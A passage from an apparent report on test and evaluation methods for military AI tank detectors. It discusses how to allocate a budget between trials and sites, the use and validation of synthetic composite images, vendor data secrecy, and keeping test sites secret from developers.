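The most obvious objection is that tanks are expensive to move and ranges are hard to book. But for a fixed budget, spending less on trials and more on sites can still pay off. If setting up at a new site costs as much as k trials, the most efficient number of trials at each site is about

n = √(k × 0.1375/0.0225)

using the variances from the illustration. With k = 20, n is about 11. A budget worth 300 trials would pay for 280 trials at one site, with a standard error of 0.152, or for ten trials at each of ten sites, with a standard error of 0.060. Even if a new site cost as much as 100 trials, the best number at each would be only about 25.

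Some of the sites can be different parts of one range, which avoids most of the transport. But these sites will share soil, climate and much of their vegetation, so they will probably understate how much woodland varies elsewhere. Filming empty ground needs no tank, so testers could collect that footage in many more places.

Digital swaps can help testers choose the few live trials the budget allows. The guidebook quotes a Defense Science Board study that recommends exploring thousands of cases in simulation and then checking the extreme ones in the real world. For a detector, testers could paste an image of a tank into several hundred scenes, pick the five with the most misses and five at random, and drive a real tank to places like them. They need the random five to estimate how well the detector does in an ordinary place.

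### Synthetic realism

A detector might miss or find a pasted tank because of a seam that no real tank has. The guidebook notes that a model's behaviour on synthetic data carries over to the real world only if the data contain the relationships the model relies on, and that neither developers nor operators usually know in advance which those are. It suggests comparing the statistical structure of real and synthetic images, for example by principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A large difference would suggest a problem with the synthetic images, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, because a faint seam might hardly affect the main components.

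Testers can check more directly by filming a tank at sites A and B, pasting the tank from A into empty footage of B, and comparing the result with the real tank at B. If the detector misses 30 per cent of the pasted tanks and 12 per cent of the real ones, the pasted images exaggerate the problem at that site. The size of the exaggeration might differ elsewhere, so the check needs several pairs of sites.

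With or without this check, many misses on pasted woodland backgrounds are a good reason to test a real tank in the woods, but that test shouldn't be skipped just because the detector missed few targets. The manual allows synthetic data in the independent test set and requires test plans to define clearly which data are real and which are synthetic. Test reports should also give separate results for the two, because thousands of composites could outweigh a few dozen live trials in a combined average.

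### Vendor secrecy

Companies may refuse to hand over training data or models they regard as trade secrets. The guidebook suggests that it may sometimes be worth asking for bids at several levels of data sharing and having testers estimate how much time and money each level would save. Full records of sites and vehicles might spare the government a dozen exploratory trials, whereas testers given no data would have to search for weak pairings in the field.

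Testers can sometimes audit a vendor's training data without seeing the images. A table of counts by vehicle type, individual vehicle, site and date would expose most of the problems that can be detected from recorded conditions, though the testers would have to trust the vendor's records or arrange for someone to check a sample of them. At a minimum, they need a list of training sites to tell which test sites are new.

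Testers also need to keep test sites secret from developers. A developer who learns where the detector failed will naturally want to collect training pictures there. That may improve the detector, but the site can no longer be used to test how the detector performs in a new place. A programme that tests several versions will therefore use up sites, so its testers need to hold some in reserve.

According to the guidebook, in some systems the government can't feed chosen inputs to the model separately from the rest of the system. That rules out background swaps, digital masks and filters. Testers can still move the tank, repaint it and film the ground after the tank has left, because these designs need only the aircraft's camera and the list of boxes the operator receives.
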